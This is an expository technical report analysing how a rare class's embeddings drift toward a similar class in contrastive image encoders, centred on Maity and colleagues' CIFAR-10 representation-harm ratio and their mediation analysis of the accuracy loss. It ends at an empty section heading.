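# Measuring whether an underrepresented class collapses onto a similar class in embedding space

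## What is being measured, and what counts as harm

In machine-learning models that handle images, text or speech, an encoder turns each input into a list of numbers called its embedding. Inputs with similar content usually receive embeddings that lie close together. Anything that comes after the encoder, such as a classifier, works only from the embeddings. If one class of inputs is rare in the training data, the encoder may give its examples nearly the same embeddings as those of a similar but more common class. Several research groups have tried to measure this collapse. The distance between two classes means little on its own, and the metrics differ mainly in what they compare it with.

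In *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced the effect using CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images per class. They trained one encoder on the full training set and another on a version that kept a random 1% of the automobiles, or about 50 images. When they plotted the embeddings, the rare automobiles had clustered with the trucks. Vague labels cannot account for this, because Krizhevsky, one of the dataset's creators, describes "automobile" as covering sedans and SUVs and "truck" as covering only big trucks, with pickups in neither class.

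The plot was made with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points in two dimensions. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that a reader cannot always infer from such a plot how strongly the original points cluster. Points at nearly equal distances from one another can appear as two distinct groups. To establish that automobiles have moved toward trucks, one has to measure distances between the embeddings themselves.

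### Contrastive learning and cosine distance

Maity and colleagues trained their encoders by contrastive learning, which needs no class labels. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. Training raises the similarity between the embeddings of the two copies (a positive pair) and lowers the similarity between embeddings of different images (negative pairs). *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) attributes the difficulty with rare classes to majority classes dominating the formation of pairs. By simple arithmetic, an automobile and a truck make up about one in 50 random pairs of CIFAR-10 images when class sizes are equal, but about one in 4,000 when only 50 automobiles are left. Training then has far fewer occasions to push the two classes apart.

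The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. Cosine distance is one minus that cosine. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors, and it ignores their lengths. For two classes l and m, with n_l and n_m examples, the average cosine distance runs over every pair that takes one example from each:

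D(l,m) = (1 / (n_l n_m)) Σᵢ Σⱼ [1 − cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)]

Here uᵢ is the embedding of the i-th example of class l, and vⱼ that of the j-th example of class m.

A two-dimensional example shows how it behaves. Let an encoder place two trucks at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and two automobiles at (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length one, so the cosine of a pair is just the sum of the products of their coordinates. The four automobile–truck pairs have distances 1, 0.4, 1.6 and 1, and D is exactly 1. Now suppose that a second encoder, trained with few automobiles, leaves the trucks where they were and puts the automobiles at (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). They have turned by about 37 degrees toward the trucks. The four distances become 0.4, 0.04, 1 and 0.4, and D falls to 0.46. (Maity and colleagues divide the second D by the first and call the result a measure of representation harm, the RH ratio of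 the next section.)

Whether anything is lost depends on how the embeddings will be used. The common test is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's embeddings and scored by how often it is right. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced the SimCLR training method that Maity and colleagues used, treats the probe's test accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the representation. A drop in average distance does not by itself imply a drop in this accuracy. In the example above, the diagonal line on which both coordinates are equal separates automobiles from trucks under either encoder, so a probe could score four out of four with both, even though D falls by more than half. Real classes have hundreds of examples and are less clearly separated, so some examples would cross the line.

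### Representation harm and allocation harm

The word "harm" in this literature goes back to a 2017 keynote at the NIPS machine-learning conference by Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher and co-founder of the AI Now Institute. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes her definitions. An allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", as in her hypothetical case of a bank whose software keeps denying mortgages to women. A representational harm occurs when a system helps to keep certain groups subordinate because of their identity, "regardless of whether resources are being withheld". One of her examples was software that classifies East Asian people as blinking when they smile.

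Harms of representation and harms of allocation can be linked. Crawford cited a 2013 report by Latanya Sweeney, which found that searches for black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The association with crime is a harm of representation regardless of who sees the advertisement. If an employer looks up an applicant and is put off by it, the applicant also misses out on a job. Maity and colleagues look for the same kind of link in a model, from the position of a class's embeddings to the errors of a classifier built on them.

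Representational harm is measured less often than allocative harm, though it is no longer neglected. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of AI ethics evaluations, counts 104 measures of representational harm and 198 of allocative harm in its corpus. According to *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), Crawford's scheme divides representational harm into stereotyping, underrepresentation, denigration, recognition and ex-nomination. In this scheme, underrepresentation refers to how seldom a group appears, and recognition bias refers to a system's inaccuracy in recognition tasks. Maity and colleagues regard the merging of automobiles with trucks as stereotyping, because it lumps a rare group together with a similar common one and erases what is distinctive about the rare group.

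That classification stretches Crawford's terms in two places. Automobiles have no social identity and nobody subordinates them, so the CIFAR-10 result demonstrates a geometric mechanism that could harm people if the classes were groups of people. Maity and colleagues also count misclassification as allocation harm, whereas Crawford meant the loss of an opportunity or resource. This difference matters especially for images because, as *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) points out, computer vision systems do not typically allocate opportunities or resources. Since misclassification can be counted, the remaining sections use "allocation harm" to mean misclassification unless a study measured something closer to a real decision.

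People see the search results and advertisements in Crawford's examples, but nobody sees a vector inside an encoder, so one can reasonably ask whom the vector harms before another component uses it. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, hold that stereotyped data representations are harms in themselves, whatever happens later in the machine-learning pipeline. A more cautious view is that the geometry is a hazard, which becomes a harm when a person is depicted or treated differently because of it. The measurements are the same on either view, but on the cautious one, establishing harm also requires linking the geometry to outcomes.

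### The exemplar model

Abbasi and colleagues also gave the first geometric formalisation of stereotyping as a harm of this kind. They borrowed from a theory in social psychology on which people judge a group by a few remembered individuals, or exemplars. In their model, P is the set of points that represent members of a minority group, and c is one of those points, the exemplar. Stereotyping moves every point p in P to

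p_α = (1 − α)p + αc

while the points of the majority group stay put. The number α measures the degree of stereotyping. At α = 0 nothing moves. At α = 1 the whole group sits on top of the exemplar. In between, each member covers the fraction α of the way to c, and all distances within the group shrink by the factor 1 − α. A variant applies the pull only to some features, so that a person might inherit the exemplar's supposed talent for mathematics without the exemplar's skill at sports.

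This is close to what happened to the automobiles, except that the exemplar belongs to the minority group. In the model, the group contracts onto one of its own members, whereas collapse onto a neighbouring class requires a pull from outside the group. The average distance between the minority and the majority falls if the exemplar lies on the side facing the majority, and grows if it lies on the far side.

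α does share a baseline problem with the later metrics, because computing it from data requires knowing where the points were before anything moved them. Abbasi and colleagues describe this problem using terms from an earlier paper by three of them. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes a construct space from an observed space. The construct space holds the qualities on which a decision ought to rest, and its distances correctly reflect how alike two people are for that purpose. The observed space holds the measurements. For example, a college may want to admit applicants with perseverance but have only a questionnaire score. Nobody can observe the construct space, so any statement about how far the measurements distort it depends on an assumption.

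Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the observed distances are nearly right. Under "we're all equal", the groups look essentially the same in the construct space, and differences in the data come from how the data arose. Abbasi and colleagues adopt the second assumption by requiring that the minority's true mean lie within a small distance ε of the majority's mean. They then search the minority points for possible exemplars, compute the α each would imply, and keep the smallest α.

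The same observed scores can imply different amounts of stereotyping, depending on this choice. Suppose three minority members have observed scores of 2, 3 and 4, with a mean of 3, and the majority's mean is 5. The method picks the member at 2 as the exemplar. If the true means are equal (ε = 0), then 3 = (1 − α)·5 + α·2, so α is 2/3 and the reconstructed scores are 2, 5 and 8. If the true means may differ by 1, the same calculation uses a true minority mean of 4 and gives an α of 1/2. If what you see is what you get, meaning the observed scores are the true scores, α is 0 and there was no stereotyping.

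Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that the equality assumption can fail, for example because women are on average shorter than men. They tested the method on synthetic data to which they had added the stereotyping themselves, so they knew the right answer. They note that no one had validated the exemplar geometry in human subjects, as others had for a rival probabilistic model. Friedler and colleagues explicitly allow the "we're all equal" view to be a moral decision to treat groups as equal whatever the facts. Neither the factual nor the moral version helps with automobiles and trucks, because an undistorted encoder should keep those classes apart, and a baseline on which they look alike would count the collapse as the ideal. Maity and colleagues replace the assumption with a second model, trained on equal numbers of examples from every class. That baseline is observable, but it is an encoder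 with its own errors, and using it requires assembling balanced data and training again.

### Other meanings of "collapse"

Collapse onto a neighbouring class shares its name with several better-known phenomena, and a metric designed for one can respond to another.

Neural collapse concerns the spread within each class. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training classifiers on seven image datasets long after the classifiers stopped making errors on the training images. The embeddings of each class shrank toward their mean, and the class means moved apart until every pair was separated by the same angle, the largest that all pairs can share. With C classes, the cosine between any two means, measured from the overall centre, approaches −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, this gives a cosine distance of about 1.11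 between automobiles and trucks, and the same distance between automobiles and horses, so no pair is more prone to confusion than any other. Papyan and colleagues used balanced data and found that generalisation and robustness improved during the extra training, so neural collapse in this form is closer to a benefit than a harm.

Tightening within a class can still affect the measurement. For vectors of length one, D(l,m) equals one minus the dot product of the two class means, and a class's mean gets longer as its members move closer together. In the example above, the second encoder has a D of 0.46. If each class contracted to a single point in its average direction, D would fall to 0.40, even though the angle between the class means would stay the same. A lower average cosine distance can therefore reflect tighter classes as well as closer ones, which is a reason to report distances within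 each class alongside D.

"Class collapse" usually refers to supervised contrastive learning, where any two images with the same label count as a positive pair. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, define it as all embeddings in a class converging to one point. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, stress that subclasses become indistinguishable as a result. If the labels are "dog" and "cat", no linear classifier can tell fluffy dogs from other dogs better than chance. In their simulation, the encoder had separated all four groups of animals by epoch 45 but merged the subclasses later in training. For vehicles, the equivalent would be losing the difference between sedans and SUVs, which the training objective draws together because they share a label.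 Automobiles and trucks, by contrast, have different labels in supervised training, and the encoder in Maity and colleagues' experiment had no labels.

The most drastic failure is the collapse of every embedding to one point. Sansone, Lebailly and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, call this representation collapse, a term easily confused with representation harm. It can happen with any method that only pulls matching inputs together, because an encoder that gives every input the same output meets that objective perfectly. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) explains that contrastive learning prevents it by pushing negative pairs apart, although the embeddings may still not use all their dimensions. In a complete collapse, automobiles would be at distance zero from trucks, horses and ships. Collapse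 onto a similar class affects only some pairs, so one can check for it by also measuring unrelated pairs. If automobiles have moved toward horses as much as toward trucks, the encoder has changed in a more general way. Minority collapse, in which rare classes merge with one another, is a different failure, and *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) shows that it can also arise in contrastive learning.

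### A distance, a baseline and an outcome

Quantifying collapse onto a neighbouring class requires choosing a distance, a baseline for it, and an outcome to check the result against. The choice of distance determines which movements are measured. Abbasi and colleagues use positions in the feature space, which capture changes in a vector's length that cosine distance ignores. The baseline can be an assumption about the undistorted groups or a balanced model. If neither is available, it has to be another distance within the same model.

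The outcome needs as much care, because a probe with a good score may have tested the wrong thing. In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, Rabby and Auer (2026) trained an encoder on 57,903 scientific articles, each broken into parts such as claim, method and result. The encoder learned to predict the embedding of a missing part from the others. A linear probe for the article's field reached an accuracy of 0.871. But when they used the predictions to search the full collection for the missing part, the encoder did no better than chance, while a plain average of the visible parts' original features recovered almost all the available information. About 99.6% of the variation in the trained embeddings reflected which kind of part a text was, and 0.4% which article it came from. For automobiles and trucks, the equivalent mistake would be to report accuracy over all ten classes, or on telling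 vehicles from animals. Either figure could stay high while the encoder confused most automobiles with trucks, so the relevant outcome is the error rate on automobiles, especially how many the classifier labels as trucks.

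## Undersampled CIFAR-10 classes compared with a balanced model

The encoder that placed automobiles among trucks was one of ten that Maity and colleagues trained on undersampled data for a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They undersampled each CIFAR-10 class in turn, trained an encoder on each resulting dataset, and trained another on the full data as a baseline. If only automobiles moved toward trucks, the cause could be something peculiar to those photographs, but rarity is the more likely cause if ships also move toward airplanes and horses toward deer.

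### Training the encoders

Each undersampled set keeps a random 1% of one class and all of the other nine. That leaves 50 images of the rare class and 5,000 of each other class, an imbalance ratio of 100. The rare class falls from 10% of the data to about 0.11%. Every encoder is a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, and the training settings are the same for the full and undersampled data. Maity and colleagues ran the main version of the experiment ten times.

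That version uses SimCLR, in which the encoder has to identify an image's matching copy within a batch, the group of images it processes at once, according to *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work* (2022). The documentation for the public code that Maity and colleagues used, *SimCLR CIFAR10*, gives a default batch size of 512. At that size, more than half of batches contain no automobiles after the cut.

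Maity and colleagues also trained encoders with SimSiam, which also starts from two altered copies of an image but has no negative pairs. The encoder embeds both copies, and a small extra network is trained to predict one embedding from the other. To keep the encoder from giving every image the same output, SimSiam treats the target embedding as fixed during each update. Maity and colleagues count SimSiam as contrastive learning, whereas *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* calls it non-contrastive because it has no negatives. If classes also move together under SimSiam, which doesn't push pairs apart, a shortage of automobile–truck pairs to push apart cannot be the whole explanation.

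### The RH ratio

To compare an undersampled encoder with the balanced one, Maity and colleagues divide one average cosine distance by another:

RH(l,m;k) = D(l,m; f_k) / D(l,m; f_bal)

Here l and m are the two classes being compared, and k is the class with only 1% of its images. f_k is the encoder trained with k rare, and f_bal is the encoder trained on the balanced data. D(l,m; f) is the average cosine distance defined earlier, computed from the embeddings that encoder f produces. In the reported results k is always l, so "automobile to truck" means the distance between automobiles and trucks when automobiles are rare. A ratio of 1 means the distance is the same in both encoders, and a ratio below 1 means the rare class is closer to the other class than it is in the balanced model. The two encoders in the earlier two-dimensional example had distances of 1 and 0.46, which gives an RH ratio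 of 0.46.

Two separately trained encoders share no coordinates, so subtracting an automobile's position in one from its position in the other would be meaningless. The average distance D avoids this problem because it depends only on the angles between embeddings within each encoder, and rotating the whole set leaves those angles unchanged. Two encoders that differ only by a rotation therefore have the same D for every pair of classes.

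*SimCLR CIFAR10* reports a test accuracy of 92.85% for a linear probe on a ResNet-34 encoder trained with its code, which gives an idea of how often the balanced model makes errors. An RH ratio of 1 means the classes are as far apart as they would be with equal data, which may still be too close for some uses.

The paper doesn't say whether the images in D come from the training set or the test set. It also doesn't say which layer the distances are measured at. During training, SimCLR passes the encoder's output through a small extra network that it later discards, and the distances could differ before and after that network. The numerator and denominator of the ratio must, however, use the same number of images. Maity, Agarwal and colleagues' conference slides, *An Investigation of Representation & Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, give the ratio with sums instead of averages, and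 the two versions agree only if both sums run over the same number of pairs.

### Results for similar and dissimilar pairs

The slides give the SimCLR ratios for six of the ten classes, four vehicles and two animals. In the table below, each row is the class cut to 1% of its images, and each column is the class the distance is measured to. The diagonal shows how the average distance within the rare class changed.

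| Rare class | Airplane | Ship | Automobile | Truck | Deer | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.077 | 0.940 | 0.974 | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Ship | 0.887 | 1.154 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| Automobile | 0.935 | 0.914 | 1.041 | 0.780 | 1.012 | 1.008 |
| Truck | 0.950 | 0.916 | 0.832 | 1.001 | 1.001 | 0.982 |
| Deer | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.006 | 1.126 | 0.953 |
| Horse | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.010 | 0.993 | 0.852 | 1.068 |

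The lowest ratios are 0.78 for automobile to truck and 0.832 for truck to automobile. For airplanes and ships, the ratio is 0.887 when ships are rare and 0.94 when airplanes are. For deer and horses, it is 0.852 when horses are rare and 0.953 when deer are. Maity and colleagues report the variation over ten repetitions as a ± figure after each ratio, which ranges from 0.006 to 0.016 across the table. Even the highest ratio, 0.953, is below 1 by about five times its ± figure, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain why any of the six ratios is below 1.

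In every row, the lowest ratio belongs to the class that Maity and colleagues regard as the rare class's neighbour. This is the best evidence in the table for collapse onto a neighbouring class, but it rests on a loose notion of similarity. They explain the pairs by noting that automobiles and trucks are both road vehicles, that ships and airplanes both have blue backgrounds, and that deer and horses are both mammals with green backgrounds. They offer this explanation alongside the results and do not measure similarity separately. They also call the pairs "semantically similar", although a shared blue background is a resemblance between photographs. An encoder whose only input is pixels may well place ships and airplanes close together because of the sky and the sea.

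The sixteen cells that pair a vehicle with an animal serve as controls because the classes are dissimilar. Their ratios range from 0.973 to 1.012 and average 0.998, so cutting a class to 50 images did not shrink distances across the whole embedding space (the worked example later in this report corrects for such a contraction). The controls also indicate how far a ratio can vary from 1 when there is little or no real effect. Compared with that variation, a ratio of 0.953 is a modest effect and 0.78 is a large one.

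Control pairs made up of two vehicles also moved closer together. Excluding the two pairs that Maity and colleagues call similar, eight cells compare one vehicle with another, and all eight ratios are below 1, averaging about 0.94. Rare automobiles moved toward ships (0.914) and airplanes (0.935) as well as toward trucks. The automobile–ship ratio is even lower than the airplane–ship ratio when airplanes are rare. A rare vehicle apparently moves toward vehicles in general and toward its closest neighbour most of all, so "automobiles collapse onto trucks" is an incomplete description. Deer and horses are the only animals in the table, which makes it impossible to check for the same pattern among animals there. The paper's appendix has a heatmap of all ten classes, including birds, cats, dogs and frogs.

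The SimSiam results come from three repetitions. The ratios are 0.834 and 0.882 for automobiles and trucks, 0.827 for deer and horses, and 0.878 for airplanes and ships. Maity and colleagues give only one figure for each of the last two pairs and don't state which class was rare. Automobiles and trucks no longer stand out, since their lower ratio differs from that of deer and horses by much less than its ± figure of 0.025. Three runs are too few to rank the class pairs, but they are enough to show that the effect does not need negative pairs. With either training method, the encoder may learn few features specific to automobiles from 50 images, and so represent them with features learned from trucks and other vehicles. The experiment does not test this explanation.

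Maity and colleagues repeated the SimCLR experiment with each rare class cut to 5% of its size, or 250 images, for an imbalance ratio of 20. They report these runs only as heatmaps in the appendix and do not discuss how the ratios differ from those at 1%. Comparing them would be useful, because a ratio that rose steadily toward 1 as images were restored would be stronger evidence that rarity causes the movement.

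### Spread and angle in the average distance

A ratio of 0.78 is easy to misread, but working out what affects D shows why it does not mean the classes are 22% of the way to merging.

With every embedding scaled to length one, D is one minus the average of all the dot products between the classes:

D(l,m) = 1 − (1 / (n_l n_m)) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ·vⱼ

The double sum factors, because adding up all the dot products gives the same result as adding up the vectors of each class first and taking one dot product at the end. Writing μ_l for the average of the vectors in class l, and μ_m for that of class m,

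D(l,m) = 1 − μ_l·μ_m = 1 − ‖μ_l‖ ‖μ_m‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two averages and ‖μ‖ is the length of an average. This length reflects the spread of the class, because embeddings that point in different directions partly cancel. Comparing a class with itself gives D(l,l) = 1 − ‖μ_l‖², which is 0 for a class concentrated at one point and approaches 1 as the class scatters. D between two classes thus depends on three quantities, namely the spread of each class and the angle between their means.

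Rearranging the same terms separates the spread from the gap between the classes:

D(l,m) = ½ [D(l,l) + D(m,m)] + ½ ‖μ_l − μ_m‖²

The first part is the average distance within the two classes, and the second is half the squared distance between their means. When two classes merge completely, their means coincide and the second part is zero, but the first part remains. The average distance between the merged classes is then the same as the average distance within them, so D reaches zero only if the merged class has also shrunk to a point.

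We can check this with the earlier example of two trucks and two automobiles. The distance within each class is 0.1 under both encoders. Half the squared gap is 0.9 under the first encoder and 0.36 under the second, so the totals are 1 and 0.46. The squared gap has fallen by 60%, while the RH ratio of 0.46 corresponds to a fall of 54%. If the automobiles had landed exactly on the trucks, the ratio would have been 0.1.

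The two readings are close in that example because both classes are tight. Photographs of automobiles vary far more, so the within-class part is likely to be larger. Let w be the average distance within the two classes divided by D(l,m), both taken from the balanced model, and suppose that the spread of the classes stays the same when one of them becomes rare. The squared gap then makes up a share 1 − w of the balanced distance, and the fall in D comes entirely out of that share. The proportion of the squared gap that disappears is

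(1 − RH) / (1 − w)

For a ratio of 0.78, this gives very different pictures depending on w.

| w in the balanced model | Fall in the squared gap | Fall in the distance between class means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 16% |
| 0.50 | 44% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 73% | 48% |
| 0.78 | 100% | 100% |

An RH ratio of 0.78 could therefore mean that the two classes moved slightly closer or that they merged completely. Maity and colleagues interpret any ratio below 1 as a sign that the rare class collapses onto the other, but the distances within each class are also needed to tell how far the collapse has gone. Those distances can be computed from the same embeddings without further training. The value of w for automobiles and trucks cannot be calculated from the ratios the study reports.

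The rare class did not become tighter, so tightening cannot explain the fall in D. Its within-class ratio, on the diagonal of the results table, is at least 1 in all six rows. Automobiles spread out by about 4% and ships by 15%. If w is 0.5 and trucks are unchanged, accounting for the automobiles' extra spread raises the estimated fall in the squared gap from 44% to 46%.

The diagonal covers only the rare class, so the truck embeddings could have moved closer to one another. But if w is 0.5 and both classes start with the same spread, the average distance within trucks would have to fall by about 90% to produce a ratio of 0.78 with the distance between the means unchanged. A drop that large is hard to believe, because the truck images were the same in both training sets. Automobiles and trucks almost certainly did move closer together, though it is uncertain by how much.

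D depends on each class only through its mean, so it also doesn't show which automobiles moved. If w = 0.5 again and trucks are as spread out as automobiles, a ratio of 0.78 could arise because every automobile shifted part of the way toward the trucks. It would also arise if 44% of the automobiles landed among the trucks and became indistinguishable from them, while the other 56% stayed where they were. A classifier might still recognize most automobiles after the first change, but it would fail on many of them after the second. Linear-probe accuracy did fall for these classes, as the next section describes, but no one could have predicted the size of the drop from the RH ratio alone.

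Dividing by the balanced distance favours the conclusion that rare classes move mainly toward similar ones, because similar classes tend to start closer together and the same movement gives a lower ratio when the starting distance is smaller. For example, if the balanced distance were 0.4 from automobiles to trucks and 1.0 from automobiles to ships, the reported ratios of 0.78 and 0.914 would correspond to almost equal falls of 0.088 and 0.086. The ranking among the vehicles might therefore not hold for absolute distances. The contrast between vehicles and animals still would, because the automobile–horse ratio of 1.008 means that automobiles moved no closer to horses, whatever the starting distance.

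### What the comparison holds fixed

The design rules out many of the differences that complicate comparisons between encoders. Both models in the ratio use the same network, training settings and images of the other nine classes. Because Maity and colleagues removed images at random, the 50 remaining automobile images should not differ systematically from the 4,950 they removed. They also undersampled each class in turn, so the comparison does not rely on one class to represent all ten.

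The balanced encoder trains on 50,000 images and each undersampled encoder on 45,050, about 10% fewer. If both make the same number of passes through the data, the undersampled encoder also gets fewer updates. With the code's default batch size, one pass takes about 98 updates on the full data and 88 on the undersampled data. Some of the fall in D could therefore come from the undersampled encoder having learned less overall.

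The vehicle–animal pairs do not fully rule this out. Less training might blur fine distinctions but not coarse ones, and *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work* suggests that contrastive training may produce features too coarse for fine-grained tasks anyway. An encoder that had learned slightly less could then confuse automobiles with trucks but still separate both from horses, which is the pattern in the table.

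Comparing the ratios when each class in a pair is rare gives better evidence. Every undersampled set has 45,050 images, and both ratios for a pair have the same denominator, so the smaller total alone would produce the same ratio whichever class was rare. For deer and horses, the ratio is 0.953 when deer are rare and 0.852 when horses are. If making deer rare does not move them farther from horses, the smaller total can account for at most 5 of the 15 percentage points in the second case. The argument is much weaker for automobiles and trucks, where the smaller total could account for up to 17 of the 22 points. The comparison also shows that the effect depends on which class is rare, which the similarity between the classes does not explain.

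Two additional measurements would settle the matter. The formula for the RH ratio specifies the rare class k separately, so one could compute the automobile–truck ratio in the existing encoder for which horses were rare. That encoder saw all 5,000 automobiles and all 5,000 trucks in a training set of the same reduced size. A ratio near 1 would show that removing 4,950 images affects the ratio only when they are automobiles or trucks. One could also train a new baseline on 4,505 images per class, which would match the reduced total exactly.

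*Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* found that SimSiam's embeddings lose some of their dimensions when the model is too small for the amount of data. Removing a tenth of the images should reduce this loss, if it has any effect, so the smaller dataset is unlikely to move automobile embeddings closer to truck embeddings.

Even with matched totals, the experiment could not separate the effect of having few automobile images from the effect of automobiles being a small share of the data, because cutting the class to 50 images changes both, as do the 5% runs. An encoder may need some minimum number of automobile images to learn what automobiles look like, or it may represent poorly any class that makes up a tiny share of its training data, however many images the class contains. This matters for datasets collected from the web, where a class can have a share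 of 0.11% and still contain many thousands of images. Such a class could be safe if the problem is too few images, but if the problem is its small share, collecting more data in the same proportions would not help.

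## How much of the CIFAR-10 accuracy loss comes from the encoder

A shortage of automobile images can cause errors at two stages. The encoder may learn poor embeddings for automobiles, and the classifier trained on those embeddings may have too few labelled automobiles to learn the class. When both stages use the same imbalanced data, as they often do, the final error rate does not show which stage caused the errors.

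Maity and colleagues separated the two stages with causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. Their treatment is undersampling a class, the mediator is the encoder, and the outcome is how often the classifier mislabels that class.

### Three classifiers

Maity and colleagues trained linear probes on a random 75% of the CIFAR-10 test images and evaluated them on the other 25%. The test set has 1,000 images per class, so a balanced probe is trained on about 750 automobiles, and the evaluation uses about 250. For an undersampled probe, they kept 1% of the rare class's training images, which leaves seven or eight automobiles and about 750 images of each other class. They combined the encoders and probes into three classifiers.

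| Classifier | Encoder | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| ŷ₀₀ | balanced | balanced |
| ŷ₀₁ | undersampled | balanced |
| ŷ₁₁ | undersampled | undersampled |

The first subscript refers to the probe and the second to the encoder, and 1 means undersampled. If y is the true class of an image, each effect is a difference between two classifiers in how often they label images of class k as class l:

TE(k,l) = P(ŷ₁₁ = l | y = k) − P(ŷ₀₀ = l | y = k)

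NIE(k,l) = P(ŷ₀₁ = l | y = k) − P(ŷ₀₀ = l | y = k)

−rNDE(k,l) = P(ŷ₁₁ = l | y = k) − P(ŷ₀₁ = l | y = k)

The total effect, TE, is the added confusion when class k is rare at both stages. The natural indirect effect, NIE, is the added confusion when only the encoder changes and the probe still has plenty of labelled examples. The reverse natural direct effect, rNDE, is the change in confusion when the probe in the fully undersampled classifier gets balanced data instead. Balanced data normally reduces confusion, so rNDE is normally negative, and −rNDE is the confusion that the undersampled probe adds. TE is the sum of NIE and −rNDE.

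Mediation analysis usually requires assuming that no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. Maity and colleagues could avoid this assumption because they chose every encoder and probe themselves. Their two-by-two experiment is missing one combination, the balanced encoder with an undersampled probe.

### Automobiles labelled as trucks

The total effect from automobile to truck is 0.798, the largest of any pair among the six classes that Maity and colleagues present in the main text. When automobiles are rare at both stages, the classifier labels about 200 more of the 250 test automobiles as trucks than the fully balanced classifier does. The indirect effect is 0.062, or about 15 more automobiles. About 8% of the added confusion (0.062/0.798) therefore passes through the encoder, and the other 92% comes from the probe's lack of labelled automobiles.

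Maity and colleagues give the indirect effect as 0.062 ± 0.001. With 250 test automobiles, a single image changes accuracy by 0.004, so the ± figure probably leaves out the uncertainty from testing on so few images, which is roughly 0.015 for a single run. The indirect effect is still clearly above zero.

Someone who already has a trained encoder could remove most of the confusion with trucks by labelling a few hundred more automobiles and retraining the probe. The remaining 6 percentage points would need a better encoder or a more powerful classifier than a linear probe.

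The 8% share also depends on which stage one changes first. Maity and colleagues changed the encoder first, while the probe had about 750 automobiles to learn from. Suppose the fully balanced classifier labels 3% of automobiles as trucks. The rate would then be 9.2% with only the encoder undersampled and 82.8% with both stages undersampled. The missing combination is a balanced encoder with an undersampled probe. If its rate were 43%, changing the encoder second would add 39.8 points, half of the total effect. If its rate were 78%, that change would add only 4.8 points, or 6%.

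The encoder probably matters more when labels are scarce. A probe trained on 750 labelled automobiles can find a boundary between two classes even if they lie close together, but one trained on seven or eight has to rely on the classes being well separated. Maity and colleagues already had the balanced encoders and the undersampled probe data, so training the fourth classifier would have taken little extra work. Without it, the encoder's share of the loss is known only for a user with plenty of labels, where it is 8%.

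### Accuracy lost through the encoder alone

If l equals k, the same formulas give the change in the rare class's accuracy. Across the six classes, the undersampled encoder alone lowers the rare class's accuracy by 7.9 to 15.5 percentage points, even with a balanced probe. These losses are large for a probe trained on as many labelled examples of the rare class as of any other.

The accuracy a class loses equals the total increase in its confusions with the other nine classes. Automobiles lost at least 7.9 points. Confusion with trucks accounts for 6.2 of those points, so confusion with other classes accounts for at least 1.7. This is consistent with the distances in the previous section, where automobiles also moved closer to ships and airplanes when they were underrepresented.

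Deer lost the most accuracy, 15.5 points, but moved the least toward a neighbour among the six classes. Their RH ratio to horses, the distance between the two classes relative to the balanced model, was 0.953 when deer were rare. Automobiles moved the most, with a ratio of 0.78 to trucks, but lost less accuracy than deer. The indirect effect from deer to horse is at most 0.062, the highest value shown for any pair of different classes. At least 9.3 of the 15.5 points therefore went to classes other than horses, and measuring only the distance from deer to horses would have missed them. Rare deer did not move noticeably closer to any of the vehicles, so most of these points probably went to birds, cats, dogs and frogs, which the main results leave out.

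The SimSiam experiments, which train without negative pairs, show a similar mismatch. Each pair of classes has two indirect effects, one for each direction of confusion.

| Pair under SimSiam | RH ratio | Indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| Deer and horse | 0.827 | 0.075 and 0.039 |
| Automobile and truck | 0.834 and 0.882 | 0.145 and 0.061 |
| Airplane and ship | 0.878 | 0.111 and 0.072 |

Deer and horses have the lowest ratio but the smallest indirect effects. The ratio matches the indirect effect even less well across training methods. The lower automobile–truck ratio is 0.834 under SimSiam and 0.78 under SimCLR, which suggests a milder collapse under SimSiam, but the larger indirect effect for that pair is 0.145 under SimSiam and only 0.062 under SimCLR. The difference between these two effects is many times the reported variation, even with only three SimSiam runs.

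The two measures do agree on which pairs are affected. Maity and colleagues found markedly higher indirect effects for the three pairs they call similar than for other pairs, and those three pairs also have low RH ratios. A low ratio therefore helps predict which class a rare class will be mistaken for, but it is a poor predictor of how many errors there will be.

Dogs lost the least accuracy of all ten classes when they were rare. Maity and colleagues suggest that this is because dogs are "arguably disconnected from other classes", which is questionable because CIFAR-10 also includes cats, which resemble dogs. The balanced model may instead already confuse many dogs with cats, leaving less accuracy to lose when dogs are undersampled. The balanced model's accuracy on each class would help to decide between these explanations.

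### Distance as the cause of the errors

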